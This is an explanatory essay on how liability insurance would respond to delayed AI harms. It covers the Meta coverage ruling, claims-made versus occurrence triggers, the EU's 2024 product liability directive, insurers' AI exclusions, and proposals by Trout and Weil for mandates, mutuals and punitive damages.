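Meta's insurers avoided the question of when the harm happened by arguing that there had been no accident. Meta faces about 3,400 complaints on behalf of children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and suits by 43 states, alleging that Facebook and Instagram addicted children by design. Meta asked its insurers to defend it under general liability policies, some dating from 2004. In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court applied California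 law and held that the insurers had no duty to defend Meta.

The court first found that the complaints alleged only deliberate conduct, because Meta had allegedly chosen its features to maximize engagement. The conduct was deliberate even if Meta had not intended any harm, and even though some plaintiffs called it negligent. An accident would have required something like a misprint in an advertisement or a chainsaw slipping. The court treated Meta's alleged failure to warn users as part of the same deliberate conduct.

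The court then asked whether some independent and unforeseen event had caused the harm. Meta pointed to the content that users posted. The court said Meta had allegedly built the platforms to deliver such content, so the harm was not "mere fortuity". It relied partly on a ruling against an opioid distributor, which had unsuccessfully blamed doctors, pharmacists and users for addiction.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg objects that most courts find an occurrence when a deliberate act has an unexpected result, and that it is unclear why software design should be treated differently from the design of any other product. The objection is serious because asbestos manufacturers also designed and sold their insulation deliberately. If deliberate design ruled out an occurrence, courts would have had little reason to spend years deciding when those injuries happened. Meta itself cited a California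 asbestos case that distinguished knowing about a general risk from knowing that harm was practically certain.

The ruling covers only the duty to defend, based on what the complaints allege. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases, and Meta asked the Delaware Superior Court to reconsider. The court refused in its *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), because under California law a company can be negligent without causing an "accident". It entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) reports that Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June. Google may get a different answer to a similar question because it can argue for its own coverage in California, according to Law360's *Google's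 Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*.

If other courts follow the ruling, developers of chatbots designed to keep people talking will have trouble getting a defense under CGL policies. A missed disease on a scan looks more like a chainsaw slipping, since nobody chose that output. But the court also cited a case in which a flooring contractor laid carpet tiles despite a known moisture risk, and the resulting damage did not count as an accident. An insurer could make the same argument about a developer that released a model knowing its error rate. Claims-made CGL policies also require an occurrence, so switching to one would not solve this problem.

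### Financial loss from faulty output

Faulty AI output can also cost people money without injuring anyone. Technology E&O policies, which are usually claims-made, cover software companies for these losses. Barnes & Thornburg warns that these policies often exclude bodily injury and define it to include emotional distress. If a user sued a chatbot developer over depression, the developer's E&O insurer could therefore exclude the claim as bodily injury, while its CGL insurer could deny coverage by arguing that there was no accident.

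Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that technology E&O policies suit companies that supply AI tools, not those that deploy them. Deployers often cannot recover much from the supplier either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims.

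The date of a claim determines which E&O policy applies, but that policy may not cover mistakes made before its retroactive date. Suppose a policy excludes mistakes made before 2025, and a model trained in 2024 gives bad financial advice in 2026. The policyholder would say the mistake was the advice, but the insurer could say it was the training. If the company updated the model in 2025, they could argue about that date too. Policies written for a lawyer's missed deadline or an engineer's wrong calculation may not define which event counts as the mistake, so an AI company would do better to define this in its policy.

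**Mergers** make it harder to date the mistake. Halbreich warned about "straddle" claims, which allege wrongdoing both before and after the closing date. AI companies seem especially exposed to these claims because a buyer will often keep running and updating the model it acquired. A plaintiff may blame the original training, the buyer's later changes and the failure to correct either. If the tail policy excludes any claim involving conduct after closing, and the new policy excludes any claim involving conduct before it, neither will pay. The buyer can try to negotiate wording that divides such a claim between the two policies.

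An occurrence policy can be useful after the insured company changes owners. One of the policies in the Meta case covered "Instagram a/k/a Burbn, Inc." from 2011 to 2012, and it was still in dispute more than a decade later. The Delaware Superior Court found no duty to defend under it because no accident was alleged, and the change of ownership played no part in its reasoning.

### How long claims can stay open

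A tail policy is useful only if it lasts as long as victims can sue. In the United States, the time limits for suing vary by state and type of claim, and many states suspend them while a victim is a child. The EU has set common outer time limits for claims over defective products, and its new rules will treat software as a product from December 9, 2026.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to AI systems whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and it treats their developers as manufacturers. Victims do not have to prove fault. Personal injury includes medically recognized and certified damage to psychological health, so some chatbot injuries could qualify. Pure economic loss does not qualify by itself, so victims of bad financial advice would need another legal basis for their claims, with its own time limits.

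Liability normally ends 10 years after the product goes on the market. The European Parliament's summary gives 25 years for personal injuries whose symptoms are slow to emerge. Bird & Bird's *Extending the limitation period in product liability claims* explains that the longer limit applies if the delay prevented the victim from suing within the first 10 years. Within these limits, victims must sue within three years of when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*.

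A model that goes on sale on December 9, 2026 could therefore lead to ordinary injury claims until December 2036 and claims for injuries that are slow to appear until December 2051. Bird & Bird adds that the period starts again when a significantly modified product goes on the market. How much retraining counts as a significant modification could matter a great deal for AI, since developers may change a model many times during its life.

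The European Union's new rules apply only to products marketed after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. IBF Solutions explains that the previous directive, from 1985, still governs earlier products. The diagnostic model released in January 2024 would therefore start under the old rules.

A three-year or five-year tail covers only a small part of a 25-year period. A developer with claims-made cover would need to get an unlimited tail or keep renewing until 2051 without losing its retroactive date or accepting an AI exclusion.

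### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Many general liability policies still don't mention AI and may cover injuries it causes. Since January 2026, insurers have had the option to add ISO's standard generative-AI exclusion to commercial general liability (CGL) policies. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* explains that the exclusion removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. It may not apply to every kind of AI. For example, a model that only classifies scans may not count as generative.

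Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation might be enough to remove coverage. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

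Insurers do not always add approved exclusions to their policies. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. *AI liability in casualty* (2026), by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, says that a softer market has slowed adoption in the US, since insurers competing for customers have less freedom to cut coverage. It forecasts that a growing number of insurers will introduce general liability exclusions for generative and agentic AI around January 1, 2027.

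A small specialty market now offers explicit AI coverage. In January 2026, Testudo launched a claims-made policy for medium-sized and large businesses that deploy generative AI. Risk & Insurance says the policy focuses on defending these businesses against litigation, including copyright and bodily injury claims. Because it is claims-made, it is a poor fit for a business that wants today's premium to cover a lawsuit in 2035, unless the business keeps renewing or buys long tail coverage.

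Triggers for other AI insurance products are harder to establish. Risk & Insurance describes Armilla's policy as requiring continuing assessments of model quality, and Howden Re says that Apollo ibott, a Lloyd's syndicate, offers general and product liability cover to AI developers. Neither source gives the trigger. Munich Re's aiSure is instead a warranty of an AI system's performance. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used public materials to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They caution that marketing can differ from policy wording, so a buyer worried about delayed harm needs to see the contract.

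The available limits are also low for a large AI developer. CSIS puts the maximum for specialty products at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is at most a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

### What the diagnostic model's insurers would pay

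Suppose the missed diagnoses cause $30 million of injury, with $5 million occurring each year from 2024 through 2029. If the developer bought occurrence policies, each has a $10 million limit, and those from 2026 onward exclude all AI. If it bought claims-made policies, the one in force in 2031 has a $25 million limit, a retroactive date of January 1, 2024, and no AI exclusion.

The example assumes that the errors count as accidents, that no other exclusion applies, that the court uses a continuous trigger and that every insurer is solvent. It also assumes that the developer hears nothing about the errors until all the suits arrive in 2031. The retroactive date applies to the injury, as in the standard claims-made CGL form. If it applied to the mistake, an insurer could argue that the mistake happened during training in 2023 and refuse to pay at all. The figures leave out deductibles and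 defense costs.

| Insurance | Amount paid |
|---|---|
| Occurrence, pro rata | $10 million |
| Occurrence, all sums | Up to $20 million |
| Claims-made, still in force in 2031 | $25 million |
| Claims-made, developer closed in 2027 with a three-year tail | Nothing |

Only the 2024 and 2025 occurrence policies can pay. Under pro rata allocation, each pays the $5 million allocated to its year. Under all sums allocation, each may have to pay its full $10 million limit, because every patient's injury was developing during both policy periods.

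The higher figure depends on that last fact. If the model had instead injured a new group of patients each year, the 2024 and 2025 policies would not cover people first injured in 2026 or later, so they would pay $10 million under either approach. A developer with old occurrence policies therefore recovers less when a defect keeps injuring new people than when it slowly injures a single group, even if the total cost is the same.

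The claims-made policy pays more in this case because its single recent limit is larger than the two older occurrence limits combined, but it still leaves $5 million uncovered. If the developer closes in 2027, its three-year tail expires in 2030, and the patients sue too late to be covered. If it had bought occurrence policies instead, the 2024 and 2025 policies would still pay their $10 million or $20 million. An unlimited tail would have kept claims-made cover available, but only for injury before the closure, which is $15 million if the developer closed at the start of 2027.

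The developer could also lose all coverage for these claims while still in business. If its claims-made insurer adds an AI exclusion at the January 2031 renewal, that year's policy pays nothing for scans the model read in 2024. The developer's earlier claims-made policies do not pay either, because no claims arrived while they were in force.

The 2024 and 2025 occurrence policies still apply despite the AI exclusion, as the ladder maker's did, because the exclusion is in a later contract and removes cover only for injury from 2026 onward. A notice of circumstances before the 2031 renewal could have preserved the claims-made cover, but this developer did not know about the missed diagnoses until the patients sued.

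## What AI insurance proposals say about delayed harm

The developer of the diagnostic model could buy insurance for seven years before anyone noticed the missed disease. During that time, its insurers would see no claim that might lead them to raise its premium or ask how it had tested the model. This is a problem for the many AI insurance proposals that count on insurers to make developers more careful as well as to compensate victims.

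Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, links the problem of delayed harm to the choice of trigger and concedes that regulation by insurance "always struggles" with long-tail risks. Trout has some reason to play the problem down, having a job at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that helps insurers price and cover AI risk. The company did not fund the article.

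### How delay weakens an insurer's influence

Insurers often base a policyholder's premium on its own past claims, which is called experience rating. A driver who crashes in March pays more at the next renewal and so has a reason to slow down. But a developer whose model misreads scans in 2024 would not pay a higher premium until the claims arrived in 2031, when the people who trained the model may have left. Trout adds that the insurer may be unable to work out which company caused the harm or what it did wrong.

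A deductible normally encourages care because the policyholder bears part of each loss, but it does nothing if the policyholder has gone out of business before the claim arrives.

Trout also cites a suggestion that delay gives underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, an incentive to charge too little for long-tail cover, because they win business now and leave the claims to their successors. This is plausible, but ignorance explains the asbestos losses at least as well, since the drafters of the 1966 policy form badly misjudged how many late injuries there would be.

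Trout says long-tail risks are especially serious for occurrence policies because the insurer can remain liable for exposures from decades ago. That suggests claims-made policies might help.

### Would claims-made policies fix this?

Claims-made policies would partly solve the problem of underpricing by making it harder to hide. If claims rise, the insurer can raise its price at the next renewal, and the person who set the old price will probably still be there to explain it.

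Claims-made policies also give some developers a reason to be careful before any claim arrives. A developer that expects to be in business in 2031 could find insurance expensive or impossible to buy then because of mistakes it makes today. Under an occurrence policy, the insurer has already accepted the risk of later claims from those mistakes at a fixed price.

A startup that hopes to sell itself within three years has much less reason to care about late claims. It can buy claims-made cover while few claims have arrived and the premium is low, then close or sell before the rest appear. Trout describes underwriters who are tempted to take the money now and leave the losses for later, but here the policyholder faces that temptation instead. If nobody buys tail cover for the later claims, the victims have no insurer to pay them.

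By the time claims arrive, it is too late to help the patients scanned in 2024, but the developer can still improve its current models, which may help future patients. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how malpractice insurers and American anesthesiologists pooled old claims to find out what had gone wrong. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the project gets part of the credit.

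Malpractice claims can take years to arrive, so this is good evidence that delayed claims can still be useful. But anesthesiologists did much the same job in 1990 as in 1980, whereas Trout and colleagues warn that lessons from AI claims may be out of date after a year or so, and a claim that takes seven years to arrive could concern a model that nobody uses any more.

### Setting a price before the claims arrive

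An insurer that cannot wait for claims has to judge developers some other way, and the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will do this well. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, quotes their central claim that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make companies reduce safety risks. Schwarcz and Wolff draw on cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to price the risk of individual companies. Some cyber insurers also hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about security failures secret, which reduced liability but made future harm more likely.

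Trout accepts much of this and thinks the law must require more disclosure. The reply is that AI insurers could also demand particular safeguards, just as cyber insurers now commonly refuse to cover companies without multi-factor authentication. Developers who take more risk would pay more even under a crude premium based on a company's size, sector and scale of deployment. Such a premium may not reward careful developers, but it could slow the whole industry.

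Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable overall. This is weaker evidence when harms are slow to appear, because cyber insurers find out quickly when they have charged too little. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised premiums, and the ratio of losses to premiums then returned to its earlier level. If the losses had taken 15 years to appear, insurers would have sold underpriced policies for 15 years before finding out.

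Nuclear power is a better comparison, since insurers had to price accidents with almost no claims to go on. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The main government estimate was once in 20,000, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Nuclear insurers also inspect plants and adjust premiums based on what they find.

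Nuclear insurers knew what kind of accident they were looking for, and a reactor accident does not usually take years to notice. Trout finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have recognized but do badly with dangers they have not thought of, such as the scale of the September 11 attacks. An insurer could test a diagnostic model for missed disease before selling a policy, but not for an injury that nobody has yet connected with AI.

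Trout and colleagues propose using such tests in place of missing claims data. Their formula multiplies the likely cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the policyholder uses AI. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, its sector and the chance of many losses at once, and adds the insurer's profit margin.

The formula has no term for how late claims arrive. An occurrence insurer would have to add one, because if claim costs rise 10% a year, a claim that arrives after seven years costs almost twice as much (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) as one that arrives immediately.

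### A mandate for catastrophes

Trout does not expect the market to produce this kind of insurance on its own. One option would be to require many AI companies to buy general cover of about $100 million each. Trout thinks insurers would then sell policies and wait to see what claims came in. They might wait a decade for claims from slow harms.

Trout prefers a narrow mandate that would require the few frontier developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. The insurer could not exclude dangers such as critical infrastructure failure, and developers could not use a pure captive, an insurance company that covers only its parent.

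Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million of coverage, so a specialized insurer would be needed. Ideally the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which would give them a direct interest in one another's safety. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association.

The proposal doesn't specify claims-made or occurrence cover. The choice would matter because the mandate applies only to frontier developers, and a company can fall behind the frontier. If it had claims-made cover and stopped buying it once the mandate no longer applied, its old models would be uninsured just as slow harms began to appear. To prevent this, the mandate would need to keep applying to those models, or at least require tail cover for claims made after the policy ends.

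The mandate would also leave out most of the harms that seem likely to surface late. Missed diagnoses and psychological injuries from chatbots are serious, but they are not usually catastrophes in Trout's sense.

In 2024, Trout proposed that frontier AI developers should have limited, strict and exclusive liability for AI catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophic, and should have to insure against that liability. "Strict" means that victims do not have to prove negligence, and "exclusive" means that they can hold only the developer liable. The proposal follows the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which directs liability for nuclear accidents to plant operators and requires them to carry insurance.

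Strict liability should help people who sue late, because they would not have to prove that a company was careless, which is hard to do 15 years later. Exclusive liability is riskier for them. They know to sue the developer, but if it no longer exists, they cannot sue the business that deployed its model, and the developer's old insurance may be their only source of compensation.

Radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure, so nuclear insurers, as with asbestos, can face claims long after a policy ends. Trout's case study of nuclear insurance is about pricing accidents, which an insurer can do well without having a sensible rule for late cancers. The Price-Anderson structure specifies who pays and how much. An AI version would also need to specify how long an old policy remains open to claims.

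Nuclear power is also imperfect evidence for a mutual. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, grew out of plant owners' worries about their own uninsured losses after the Three Mile Island accident, and owners usually discover such losses quickly. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers harm to the public, consists of ordinary insurance companies.

### One defect, many claims

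A single flaw in a widely used model could harm people through thousands of businesses. Leung and colleagues note that a foundation model's failure may produce claims against many policyholders at once. Some of those businesses would have occurrence policies and others claims-made policies, so two people with the same injury from the same flaw could have very different chances of compensation.

The result for each business may also depend on the aggregation clause. Suppose one defect leads to 40 claims against a company, with ten arriving each year from 2027 to 2030. Each year the company buys a claims-made policy that pays up to $10 million in total, after a $500,000 deductible on each claim. Under an aggregation clause, all 40 might count as one claim made in 2027, with a single deductible.

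| Cost of each claim | Insurers pay if the claims are separate | Insurers pay if they form one 2027 claim |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $400,000 | Nothing | $10 million |

Grouping hurts the company when the claims are large, because one year's limit applies to all $40 million of losses. It helps when each claim is smaller than the deductible. The policy year the claims fall in can reverse the result. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the start of 2028, the company recovers only $5 million on separate $1 million claims, all from 2027, but still recovers $10 million if the claims are grouped. Neither side can be sure which reading it will prefer until the claims arrive, so vague wording makes a lawsuit likely.

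Trout and colleagues recommend settling in advance whether related losses count as one event. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts traditionally ask whether losses were close together in time and place, which makes little sense for a model that runs in many places at once. An AI policy could specify, for example, whether similar false outputs caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss. It should also specify which year that loss belongs to, since the training, the first injury and the first claim may all fall in different years.

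Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers covering businesses that build on other companies' models exclude losses caused by the underlying model. Three providers account for more than 80% of the market for underlying models, so one defect could otherwise overwhelm an insurer. To apply the exclusion, a claims adjuster may need detailed logs and may have to rerun the original prompts on the underlying model. If a claim involving a 2024 model is made in 2031, the provider may no longer run that model, and the business may have deleted its logs. Insurers that want to apply the exclusion to late claims should require policyholders to keep the evidence.

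Trout and colleagues ask industry bodies to draft standard trigger wording but do not choose between claims-made and occurrence coverage. This may be because they expect frequent updates to make losses appear sooner than they do with toxic substances. Updates remove defects and limit the number of people exposed, but they do not speed up the diagnosis of someone the old version has already harmed, and that delay determines which policy pays.

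### Who pays if the developer is gone?

Four remedies could protect people whose injuries surface after a developer has gone out of business. The AI insurance proposals contain two of them, and the other two are inferred from older kinds of insurance.

| Remedy | Who pays if the developer fails | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tail cover | The tail insurer, if the developer paid in time | Inferred from malpractice insurance |
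| Occurrence cover with a reporting deadline | The insurer from the year of injury, until the deadline | Inferred from occurrence policies and the EU's time limits |
| Industry mutual | The mutual, with money from surviving members | Proposed for AI |
| Public backstop | The government, above the private layers | Proposed for AI |

**Compulsory tail cover** has to be paid for while the developer still has money. The doctors at Hahnemann got their tail cover only because the bankrupt owners could still find $6.2 million. A regulator could avoid this problem by making developers pay for the tail in instalments from the start. In the earlier example, the tail cost 153.9, so spreading it over four years would add about 38.5 to each premium and nearly double the first one. The insurer would then be promising to pay claims that arrive much later, a commitment that claims-made policies were designed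 to avoid.

**Occurrence cover with a reporting deadline** would let people claim on old policies until a set date, after which insurers would face no new claims on them. A 25-year deadline would roughly match the EU's limit for injuries that are slow to appear. A ten-year deadline would be cheaper but would exclude some of the people who most need the cover. The policies could still pay if the developer closed or stopped renewing, as long as the insurer survived.

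A mutual insurer can outlive any one member and charge the others for that member's old claims. But a mutual of AI developers would have few members, and a disaster that ruined one might badly damage the rest. New developers would also be reluctant to join if their premiums paid for mistakes in models they had never worked on. Trout and colleagues discuss "residual liability", under which the rest of the industry pays whatever a bankrupt company cannot. This also depends on other companies surviving to pay.

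**A public backstop** is the most durable option. Under Price-Anderson, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government provides a backstop beyond that. Trout and colleagues favor something similar for AI, partly because governments end up paying for large disasters anyway. In return, they want the government to impose security requirements and perhaps charge premiums, since free protection would encourage developers to take more risk.

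The patients with missed diagnoses would get little from either AI proposal. Their $30 million in losses is far below the level at which a backstop like Price-Anderson's would start paying, and a mutual for catastrophes would not cover them. Compulsory tails or occurrence cover with a long deadline would suit them much better. AI insurance proposals have concentrated on the largest disasters, where the market is weakest, but slow and fairly ordinary injuries could still go uncompensated.

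### Harms too large for any claim

Some disasters would be too large for any of these remedies. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor calls such harms "practically non-compensable". If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A lesser catastrophe might stop the courts from working, or lead to damages that no company or insurer could pay. Weil thought insurance policies topped out at around $10 billion.

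Weil's answer is to make developers pay earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse. Courts would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the risk that the developer took. In Weil's example, a system carries two risks: a 0.01% chance of a million deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are

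1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 + 8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100.

At $10 million per life, which US regulators use and which is somewhat more than courts tend to award, this comes to $81 billion. Courts would spread that sum across the smaller cases that such a system might cause, and would award more where preventing the actual harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

This would require a large change in the law. US courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. The change could also make developers harder to insure. Trout and colleagues note that limiting punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, but Weil, who contributed to their report, wants to expand them.

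The scheme also depends on some warning, such as a near miss, before a catastrophe. The victim of a near miss can sue, and an occurrence or claims-made policy could cover the claim if the policy includes punitive damages. A slow harm, however, might spread widely before anyone sued. If a catastrophe came with no earlier lawsuit and left no working court, no one could bring a claim under either kind of policy.
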